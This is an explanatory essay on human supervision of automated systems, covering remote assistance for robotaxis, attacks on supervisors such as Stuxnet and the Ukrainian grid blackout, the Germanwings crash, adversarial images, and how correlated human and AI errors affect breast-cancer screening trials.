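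A low speed limit reduces the harm remote staff can do when they move a vehicle. Waymo told Congress that some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but that nobody had done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph hits with 25 times the energy of the same car at 2 mph. The drawback of the lower limit is that a car stuck somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing, can't get clear quickly.

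### The crash record of a remotely assisted fleet

None of these cases shows how much harm remote supervisors do overall. The largest relevant record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

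The comparison group is all human drivers on non-freeway streets in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. The human injury rate comes from police reports, and Waymo adjusted it upwards because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the 82% is the improvement over existing traffic, not over a sober, attentive driver.

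Waymo's remote assistants were available throughout those miles, so the figures cover the cars and the assistants together. Bad advice from the assistants cannot have caused more than 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, because that is the total from all causes, including other drivers' mistakes. Even with any errors the assistants made, the fleet had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

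The record cannot show whether the agents made the fleet safer, because there are no comparable miles driven without them. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely. That is plausible, since an agent may recognise a situation that the car's software does not. But the same 82% could result if good and bad advice cancelled each other out, or if the agents had almost no effect on crashes.

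Crash records also leave out near misses. The Austin event caused no collision, so it is not counted in the 0.67. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit school-bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. If he is right, a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be worse in a rare situation where a mistake could kill a child. To find out how much of that risk comes from the agents, investigators would need to find the agents' wrong answers in the logs and replay those cases without the answers, as engineers can do with test drivers' takeovers.

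## Attacks that reach the system through its supervisor

The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin presumably made an honest mistake, but an attacker who had taken over that agent's account could have sent the same answer on purpose. A car that never consults a remote agent does not have this weakness.

A system's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could get in or interfere. Adding a supervisor enlarges it, because the supervisor needs a display, an account, often a communication link, and authority over the machine. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov recommend several diverse layers of protection for self-driving vehicles, but want developers to weigh the benefits against the added complexity and attack surface.

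An attacker can falsify the information the supervisor sees, take over the supervisor's access, or overload the supervisor with work. The supervisor may also be the attacker. A defence against one of these threats may do nothing about another. For example, a stronger password makes the supervisor's account harder to take over but does not correct a false gauge reading.

### A false picture of the plant

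Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, interfered with industrial control computers. Its likely target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The code took over the monitoring system and kept the operator unaware of the attack, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Even an alert operator can't notice a problem if every reading comes through the system under attack.

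Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) calls Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Up to 10% of centrifuges of this type broke each year even without an attack, so operators who found a broken one had good reason to suspect poor manufacture. An attack that resembles a familiar fault can mislead people even after they have seen the damage.

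### Stolen access in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, relies on interviews with the companies' staff because the US team could not examine the technical evidence itself. The companies believe the attackers had obtained genuine login details beforehand. The attackers switched off the power through remote connections, so the equipment was responding to commands that appeared to come from authorised people.

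The attacks on the three companies took place within 30 minutes of each other. The attackers also erased data and disabled equipment, which CISA interprets as an attempt to hinder recovery. Staff went to substations and restored the supply by hand. Power was back within a few hours, according to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack*. The companies were still operating under constraints when the US team published its account two months later.

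The attackers got in through staff accounts, but it was also staff who ended the blackout, because they could work without the computers. Replacing them with automation would have left fewer accounts to steal, but might have made the blackout much longer. Removing only the remote access would have kept the crews who could restore power, though someone would have had to go to a substation for routine switching.

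### Too much to check

An attacker who can't deceive a supervisor may still be able to overwhelm her with false alarms. Suppose she can check 20 alarms an hour and catches 75% of the real faults among them. An attacker then sets off 180 false alarms on top of the usual 20, so she can check only one in ten. If she can't tell which to check first, her chance of catching a particular fault falls to 7.5%, and her miss probability *m* rises from 25% to 92.5%, even though she checks each alarm as well as before.

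Such overloads can also happen by accident. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote agents at about the same time. Some cars waited long enough for a reply to add to the congestion. If a company has only enough staff for an average day, an attacker who can cause a surge in requests can overload them.

### A pilot who intended harm

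On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. After the captain left the cockpit during the cruise, the co-pilot was alone. He set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked while people outside called and knocked. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing everyone on board. *Final Report* (2016), from the French accident investigators at BEA, describes these events.

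The autopilot was working normally and followed instructions from a pilot authorized to give them. An air traffic controller asked about the aircraft's altitude within three minutes of the start of the descent, and the captain was soon trying to get back into the cockpit, but neither could reach the controls.

Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the assumption that the threat would come from outside the cockpit. BEA considered designs that would let the crew open the door against the wishes of a pilot inside, but recommended none of them. It judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater danger, and the alternative designs either weakened protection against such attacks or added cost with little or no security benefit.

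The co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, but neither he nor his doctors had reported this to the airline or the aviation authorities. BEA made recommendations on medical checks, confidentiality rules, support for pilots, and the loss of income pilots face if they report that they are unfit to fly. These measures might keep a dangerous pilot out of the cockpit, whereas better monitoring of the flight would have revealed the danger only after the descent began.

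### Can an altered image fool a person too?

Supervisors can also defeat attacks that would succeed against a machine alone, such as adversarial examples. These are inputs designed to make an ML component give a wrong answer, often photographs with small changes that a person would dismiss as noise or not notice.

A second ML model may be a poor defence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to mislead a group of ten image classifiers. The same alterations misled two other classifiers 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of image.

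Elsayed and colleagues then showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by distracting patterns. In one test, neither available answer was correct. For example, a person might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the machine, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Overall, people chose the answer the alteration favoured significantly more often than chance. The effect was clear among faster responses but not statistically significant among slower ones. The alterations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time.

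Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People who viewed the images briefly made more errors on altered images than on images with the same alterations applied upside down. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 4 to 9 percentage points, and the standardised effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.66, usually considered medium. This does not appear to be an independent replication of the 2018 experiment, because the number of participants in each part of the test is exactly the same.

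In a cat-or-dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the alterations and 8.9% with the upside-down versions. Some of that difference may be because the alterations hid useful parts of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three larger experiments, each with almost 400 people, in which participants compared two slightly different versions of a photograph for as long as they liked. When asked which looked more like a cat, for instance, they chose the version altered in that direction about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Participants could have this slight preference and still recognise what the photograph showed.

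Other experiments suggest that people and machines have less in common. Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often anticipate a machine's answer to an adversarial image. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found only weak agreement between people and machines, and it fell to near chance when they controlled for details such as the choice of images and possible answers.

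The newest test used image classifiers that developers had trained to resist small alterations. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers without a time limit. On the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices at about chance (48.6% to 51.3%). The majority choice of other people predicted them 85% to 87% of the time.

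These images were artificial, so the agreement among people does not prove that the people were right. But it shows that an image a classifier labels with high confidence may not convince a person. A supervisor needs to be able to disagree with the classifier in this way to serve as a separate layer of protection.

That advantage may shrink as models improve. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small image alterations designed with ordinary networks barely affected people, while those designed with more robust networks could strongly disrupt their judgements. If developers block the attacks that fool only machines, more of the remaining ones may work on people too. However, *SCOOTER* (2025) found little relationship between the number of models an altered image fooled and whether people noticed the alteration.

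Unlike many supervisors, the participants in these image experiments did not see a machine's answer before giving their own. An attacker who fools only the tool can still benefit from automation bias, because a radiologist sees the tool's confident but wrong reading beside the scan. Asking her to record her own opinion first would make better use of her resistance to altered images, but would take time on every scan.

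### Why an average failure rate misleads

The probabilities *q* and *m* are averages over the demands that happen to arise, but an attacker can choose the demand. The hospital's better tool was wrong on 50 scans in 10,000, and the radiologist missed 40% of those errors. An ordinary scan therefore has a 0.2% chance of producing a dangerous error that the radiologist misses.

Suppose an attacker has a scan that always fools the tool, and submits it when a tired radiologist would accept 70% of such errors. The attack has a 70% chance of success, 350 times the figure for an ordinary scan. Even with an *m* of 40%, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the radiologist catches the first attempt and reports it, the hospital can stop the others. A supervisor who reports attacks may therefore give more protection against them than one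 would expect from *m* alone.

Accidents can make the machine and its supervisor fail together, but an attacker can deliberately look for a single action that defeats both. If both rely on the same sensor, someone who falsifies its readings may deceive them every time.

Estimating how often someone will attempt an attack is even harder. Before December 2015, there were no confirmed blackouts caused by hackers, so an estimate based on past cases could have put the frequency at zero. Past figures also become outdated when attackers change targets or learn new methods. It is more useful to describe a particular attack, estimate its chance of success and its consequences, and calculate the risk for a range of attempt rates.

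Suppose that a remote supervisor reduces a plant's expected accidents from 0.010 to 0.004 a year. Suppose also that the remote connection gives attackers a new way to cause an equally serious accident, and that one attempt in five would succeed.

| Attempts to use the connection | Accidents added per year | Net effect of the supervisor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.0002 | 0.0058 fewer accidents |
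| Once in 100 years | 0.002 | 0.004 fewer accidents |
| Once in 10 years | 0.02 | 0.014 more accidents |

The supervisor stops being worthwhile at 0.006 ÷ 0.2 = 0.03 attempts a year, or about one every 33 years. Perhaps nobody knows whether attempts will be rarer than that. If better protection reduces the chance of success from one in five to one in 50, the break-even point becomes about one attempt every three years, and the supervisor reduces accidents across the whole range in the table. An engineer who used only the middle row would have approved the original connection without seeing how much the decision depended on the guessed rate of attempts.

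The calculation needs a further adjustment if one attack can reach several sites. The attacks in Ukraine hit three power companies within half an hour, and random failures would rarely occur so close together. When failures coincide, repair crews and emergency services have to deal with all of them at once.

### Defences and their safety costs

Independent instruments protect against a falsified main display, provided their readings don't pass through the same computers. A gauge wired directly to a control panel could show an operator that the pressure is rising when the screen shows it as steady. But instruments sometimes disagree because one of them is faulty, and the operator may then shut down a healthy plant. An extra instrument with its own network connection also gives an attacker another possible way in.

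Limits on authority reduce what someone can do with a stolen account. For remote staff who only need to watch, CISA recommends a connection whose hardware carries data in only one direction, because an attacker might change a limit set in software. Such a connection also prevents an honest expert from helping in an emergency. For staff who do need control, CISA recommends that the operator grant remote access for a limited time. The expert may have to wait while a busy operator sets up the connection.

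An authenticated link checks who is sending a command. CISA advises using more than one kind of proof and avoiding combinations that a thief could easily steal together. If the check wrongly locks out one genuine supervisor in 200, it can add up to half a percentage point to *m*. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring less proof to stop the system than to start it, but only where stopping is safe. On a motorway, an attacker could cause a crash by forging a stop command.

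If two people must approve an action, an attacker has to deceive, coerce or impersonate both. This requirement is least useful when both people look at the same false display. It also adds the second person's response time to the first's, so it suits a planned change to a chemical process better than an emergency stop.

Manual fallback can limit the damage after other defences fail. CISA tells organisations to practise running or shutting down a process safely while assuming that its control system is actively working against them. Manual fallback requires staff, tools and regular practice, and people who know how to operate equipment by hand could also misuse it.

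### The two-person cockpit rule

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA (2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. A cabin attendant would normally come into the cockpit when one pilot left. Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, adopted the rule the same day, although its chief executive had just said it was unnecessary (Reuters, *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule*, 2015).

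EASA relaxed its position in July 2016 and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. Their association said the rule did not increase safety and caused other problems, including "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", according to the Associated Press (2017).

In May 2026, EASA reversed course again. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restores two authorised people in the cockpit as the preferred arrangement, mainly because a pilot left alone might become incapacitated. It cites four serious events in fifteen years, including the Germanwings crash and a 2024 Lufthansa incident in which a co-pilot fell ill while alone in the cockpit. The recommendation is not binding, and national authorities may accept an alternative that an airline shows to be equally safe.

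The attendant cannot fly the aircraft, so the value of the rule depends on what goes wrong.

| Event while one pilot is out | Effect of having an attendant in the cockpit |
|---|---|
| The other pilot falls ill | The attendant can raise the alarm and open the door |
| The other pilot tries to crash the aircraft | The attendant may deter the attempt or let the captain in, but may be unable to stop it |
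| An intruder is waiting near the door | The door may stay open longer while people change places |
| An emergency starts in the cabin | One fewer attendant is available to help |
| The attendant is the attacker | The rule lets the attacker into the cockpit |

The BEA thought the rule would probably make a deliberate crash more difficult, but not impossible. In 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately crashed the plane, and the co-pilot, who was in the cockpit with him, could not stop him.

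EASA's new conditions address several of the added risks. The attendant needs training and more than a year's experience with the airline, and must not sit in a pilot's seat. Senior cabin crew should stay in the cabin in case of an emergency there, and airlines should keep the door open for as little time as possible. EASA says that experience in countries where the rule is mandatory, including the United States, China and Japan, has not shown that the risks it introduces outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. That experience is reassuring about the rule's side effects, but deliberate crashes are too rare for it to show how many the rule has prevented.

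## When human and machine fail on the same cases

An attacker may search for an input that defeats both a machine and its supervisor, but ordinary hard cases can also defeat both. A faint tumour in dense breast tissue, for example, is difficult for both a radiologist and software to detect. If both tend to miss the same tumours, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often they will both miss one.

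A supervisor and a machine can fail on the same case because it is hard for both, as when a tumour is faint, or because the supervisor sees the machine's wrong answer and follows it. Hiding the machine's answer prevents only the second kind of shared failure.

### A model of breast screening

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a system in which software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). A trained professional, called a reader, looks at both the mammogram and the marks and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The equations cover only women who have cancer, so a failure always means that the reader did not recall a woman who needed more tests. Equations of the same form describe false alarms.

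For one type of case, the system can fail in either of two ways. The software misses the cancer, with probability *q*, and the reader then misses it too, with probability *m*. Or the software marks the cancer correctly, with probability 1 − *q*, and the reader still doesn't recall the woman, with probability *w*. Adding the two gives:

failure = *w*(1 − *q*) + *mq*

In the original notation, *q* is P(Mf), *m* is P(Hf|Mf) and *w* is P(Hf|Ms). Here *w* covers every wrong decision that follows a correct mark, including those the reader would have made without the software, so it is broader than wrongful overrides.

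The failure rate for a whole screening programme is the sum over all types of case, each weighted by its frequency *p*:

system failure = Σ *p* × [*w*(1 − *q*) + *mq*]

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with two types of cancer. The figures are invented, though the researchers consider their orders of magnitude realistic.

| Type of cancer | Share of cancers | *q* | *m* | *w* | Failure rate |
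|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 10% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.605 |

The system failure rate is 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189, so the programme misses about 19% of cancers.

### Which machine errors matter

The formula for one type of case can also take this form:

failure = *w* + *q*(*m* − *w*)

Even if the software were perfect, with a *q* of zero, the failure rate would still be *w*. The term *m* − *w* is how much more often the reader fails when the software is wrong than when it is right. If it equals 1, the reader is right exactly when the software is. If it is zero, the reader does equally well either way, perhaps because the reader ignores the marks. In the example, *m* − *w* is only 0.04 for easy cancers but 0.50 for difficult ones.

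Suppose the developers can reduce the number of cancers the software misses by 90%, but only for one type of cancer. The table shows the result for 10,000 women with cancer.

| Software | Cancers the software misses | Cancers the programme misses | System failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,040 | 1,890 | 0.189 |
| Ten times better on easy cancers | 473 | 1,868 | 0.187 |
| Ten times better on difficult cancers | 671 | 1,706 | 0.171 |

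Correcting 567 of the software's errors on easy cancers prevents only 23 cancers from being overlooked, because readers already find most of the easy cancers that the software misses. Correcting 369 errors on difficult cancers prevents about 185 from being overlooked. A hospital that compared the two improved versions by their own accuracy would buy the one corrected on easy cancers, which misses 473 cancers, and its programme would overlook 162 more cancers than if it had bought the other version.

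These results assume that readers behave the same way with the better software, although people may check a more reliable machine less carefully. Strigini and colleagues think the assumption may hold in screening, because fewer than 1% of the women have cancer, so readers may see too few of the software's misses to notice that misses have become rarer.

A large *m* − *w* also doesn't prove that the software influences the reader. The "difficult" group may mix cancers that the reader and the software both usually find with cancers that both usually miss. The reader would then tend to miss the same cancers as the software even if the reader ignored it. The difference doesn't measure the benefit of having the software either, because that depends on how well readers do without it.

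### Why averages mislead

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same cases. Strigini and colleagues use it to separate what the averages reveal from what they hide:

system failure = average *w* + average *q* × average (*m* − *w*) + covariance of *q* and (*m* − *w*)

With the figures above, that is 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 + 0.014 = 0.189. The averages alone give 0.175, or 175 missed cancers in 1,000 instead of 189. The covariance is positive because the software fails most often on the cancers for which readers most need its help. If the software were strongest on those cancers, the covariance would be negative and, with the same averages, the programme would miss fewer than 175.

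The same effect makes a single figure for *m* unreliable. The average *m* across all cancers in the example is 25%, but readers miss 46% of the 1,040 cancers that the software misses, because a large share of those are difficult. After the software improves on easy cancers, readers miss 80% of the 473 it still misses, although their skill and effort on each type of cancer haven't changed. The share rises because only the hardest errors are left, whereas in the earlier CT example it rose because readers changed their threshold. Both effects could occur at once.

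Trials can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often include an unusually large number of cancers so that a trial doesn't take years, and the mix of cases may differ from ordinary practice. If 20% of the cancers in a trial were difficult instead of 10%, the system failure rate would be 0.235 and the overall *m* would be 61%, and neither figure would be right for the clinic. The failure rates for each type of cancer can still apply in the clinic if the types are well chosen and readers behave as they did in the trial. With many narrow types, the cases within each are more alike, but there are fewer of them from which to estimate three probabilities.

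### Do an 80% person and a 70% AI miss only 6%?

The paper presenting the LabSafety Bench test concluded that current AI models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards correctly. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects that it should have judged the person and the AI together. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, Radpour calculates that together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the person is a tired night-shift worker who finds only half the hazards, together they miss 15%.

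Radpour is right that an imperfect AI may still be a useful second check, but the 6% figure is correct only if the worker and the AI fail independently. Radpour asserts that the errors of an advisory AI "remain largely uncorrelated with human attentional failures", but reports no measurement. This is plausible for lapses caused by fatigue, since software doesn't get tired. It is less plausible for a hazard that few people have written about, which may be missing from both the worker's training and the AI's.

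Suppose that half of the hazards are obvious and half are obscure. The person misses 5% of the obvious ones and 35% of the obscure ones, which averages 20%. The AI misses 10% and 50%, which averages 30%. Even if neither influences the other, both miss 0.5% of the obvious hazards and 17.5% of the obscure ones, or 9% overall. Multiplying the two averages gives only 6%. The other 3 percentage points are the covariance between their miss rates, a correction that Strigini and colleagues also derive for a reader and software that search separately.

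Catch rates of 80% for the person and 70% for the AI are not enough to determine how many cases both miss. That share could be as low as zero, if the AI finds everything the person misses, or as high as 20%, if it finds none of it.

### Borrowing a formula from nuclear power

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long had to estimate how one error raises the chance of another. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives formulas for this as part of THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The formulas start from *k*, the probability of failing at a task on its own, and raise it if the previous task has failed. In the table, the AI's search is the previous task, with a 30% chance of failure, and the person's search is the next one, with a *k* of 20%.

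| Dependence | Formula | Person misses a hazard that the AI missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 20% | 6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 24% | 7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 31% | 9% |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

THERP was made for tasks that people do one after another, such as setting two instruments, so applying it to a person and an AI is only an analogy. It also has no level for a person who is especially good at finding what the AI misses.

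The joint miss rate in the last row is higher than the 20% of hazards the person would have missed alone. Shared difficulty alone cannot push the rate past 20%, so this can happen only if the AI makes the person worse. For example, someone who stops searching and just reads the AI's list will miss everything the AI misses.

Each formula raises *k* by a fraction of the gap between *k* and certain failure. The fraction is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. With these miss rates, the AI does more harm than good when the fraction exceeds about 58%, assuming the person acts on every hazard the AI finds.

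Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these percentages never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate them from the errors of students who started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%.

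These estimates are very rough. Each comes from only 12 to 16 attempts, one or two of which included a double failure, and pairs without any double failure do not appear. But they give little support for assuming "low" dependence by default. Where nobody has counted joint failures, an engineer could calculate the risk at several levels of dependence and see whether the decision changes.

### Early mammography tools

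Breast screening has better evidence, because later tests and follow-up reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. In a British trial in the early 2000s, 50 readers examined 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. They saw each set once with a detection tool's marks and once without. The tool put about two marks on each set on average, so many of the marks were false alarms. On average, the tool made no significant difference to the readers' decisions.

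That trial included few cancers that the tool had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, either by marking only the wrong places or by marking nothing. Twenty readers examined the set with the tool's marks, and 19 others examined it without them.

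| Cases | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The readers in the right-hand column never saw the tool's output, so their results show the difficulty that people and the tool share. They missed 10% of the cancers that the tool could find and 54% of those it left unmarked. Readers who used the tool missed 79% of the unmarked cancers. The extra 25 percentage points suggest that the tool also influenced them.

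Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers were reassured when the tool made no marks. The readers were used to it marking almost anything suspicious, so an unmarked mammogram seemed likely to be normal. The same habit would have helped them with healthy women, whom they recalled less often than the other group did.

Some of the difference may have another cause, because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the tool did slightly worse even on correctly marked cancers, though that gap was not statistically significant. Perhaps those readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Excluding them raised the share of correct decisions on unmarked cancers to 33% with the tool and 54% without it, which is still a large gap. The tool missed cancers far more often in this set than in real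 screening, so the experiment can't show how many cancers such tools caused clinics to miss.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalyzed the original trial's data on 50 readers and 180 cases and found two opposite effects that the average had hidden. For the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, the tool raised detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, it lowered detection of 15 relatively difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

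The size of the harm is uncertain because the researchers grouped the readers and cancers after the results were in, and six readers is a very small sample. If the pattern is real, the tool slightly helped most readers on the cases where they least needed help, but hindered the best readers on the cases where their skill was most valuable.

### The Swedish trial

The best current evidence comes from a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

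| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, but it rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

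An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reported that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

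The technology had changed a great deal since the British trial. The Swedish system used a neural network trained on mammograms. It highlighted suspicious findings and also gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

The radiologists' role had also changed. In the British trial, the tool added marks for a human reader. In Sweden, the AI's score helped determine how many radiologists read each woman's examination. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, so the AI never cleared anyone by itself.

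This arrangement puts more human effort into mammograms the AI scores as high-risk and less into the rest. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram instead of the usual two. That could make it more common for the radiologist and the AI to miss the same cancer, but the interval-cancer results suggest that any such harm didn't outweigh the benefit elsewhere. Because the trial tested the whole arrangement against double reading, it can't show how much of the effect came from the scores and how much from the highlighting, or how often a radiologist trusted the AI when it was wrong.

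### Whether newer AI finds what radiologists miss

Researchers can also use interval cancers to test for dependence, by running an AI on the earlier mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal. *Performance across different versions* did this with two versions of a commercial model, using data from Norway's screening programme. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%.

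The update therefore improved the AI only on cancers that radiologists were already finding, much like the improvement on easy cancers in the model. Still, both versions gave their highest score to almost half of the cancers that screening had missed. A high score could prompt a radiologist to look again, though it is not a decision to recall someone.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar test of Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms. With 39 months of follow-up, the AI found 54.1% of all cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The AI missed 46% of all cancers but 75% of interval cancers, the ones that screening had missed. In terms of the THERP formulas, the increase from 46% to 75% covers about 54% of the gap between the AI's usual miss rate and certain failure, which is close to "high" dependence.

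Nobody had been following the AI's advice on those mammograms, so the dependence comes from the cases themselves. Some of the mammograms may have shown no visible cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined mammograms from 119 women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%), even in hindsight. Better software or more careful readers may find some of the other 37 cancers, but a different kind of scan or more frequent screening might help more with the 82.

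### Separate information

One way to make the supervisor and the machine less likely to fail on the same cases is to give the supervisor information that the machine lacks. A directly wired gauge does this for a plant operator. Similarly, a radiologist might compare a new mammogram with one from two years ago, while the AI examines only the new one.

Weak evidence suggests that even separate display areas help. In the reactor simulation, Yang and Park estimated that dependence was 26 percentage points lower when two actions took place in different areas of the display. Their analysis is preliminary, though, and the actions also differed in other ways.

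Giving the supervisor separate information has drawbacks. Finding an old mammogram and comparing it with the new one takes time. The AI might also find more cancers by itself if it used the old mammograms, but then the supervisor's information would no longer be separate. A hospital would have to test whether the gain was greater than the loss of independence.

### Recording the human judgement first

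A reader who decides before seeing the machine's output cannot be misled by it at that stage. The researchers in the British studies told readers to look at the mammograms as usual before looking at the tool's marks, but nothing forced them to. Strigini and colleagues had warned that readers might not follow such a procedure, perhaps unconsciously. A computer can enforce the order by hiding the output until the reader has entered a decision.

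The reader may still abandon a correct decision afterwards, as some physicians in the dermatology experiment did. One safeguard is to keep the original decision and send any disagreement to someone else. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar method used in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result, and the case went to a consensus meeting if any of the three raised a suspicion. This method found more cancers than ordinary double reading.

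ScreenTrustCAD also found that one radiologist plus the AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more. The ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The larger gain in the trial where radiologists could see the AI's output doesn't show that seeing it works better, because the trials tested different arrangements on different women. *Ten Years* advises against using even its own pooled result for this reason.

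Acting on every suspicion produces more false alarms. In the British test of Google's AI, the first reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of women without cancer, and the AI 5.7%. If these errors were independent, at least one of the two would flag 10.2% of these women. A consensus meeting can clear most of those flagged, but it takes several radiologists' time, and the AI's output can sway its members just as it can sway a single reader.

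Recording decisions before seeing the AI's output also produces the data needed to measure dependence. After a year, a hospital could count how many of the AI's misses its radiologists had caught before seeing the output, and how often they changed a correct decision after seeing it. The method can't help a driver who has three seconds to brake, and radiologists lose any time they might have saved by starting from the AI's result.

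### Referring the right cases

Supervisors can also contribute more by concentrating on cases where people do well compared with the machine, which are not necessarily the cases the machine most often gets wrong. Suppose a hospital has enough staff for a radiologist to decide 1,000 additional cases without the AI (the figure is invented).

| Type of mammogram | AI is wrong | Radiologist alone is wrong | Effect of referring 1,000 cases |
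|---|---|---|---|
| Scars from earlier surgery | 6% | 2% | 40 fewer errors |
| Very dense tissue | 20% | 25% | 50 more errors |

A system that refers cases when the AI is uncertain would probably refer the women with dense tissue, because the AI makes more errors there. Referring them would add 50 errors, while referring the women with scars would remove 40. For dense tissue, the hospital might do better with another kind of scan, which would help both the radiologist and the AI.

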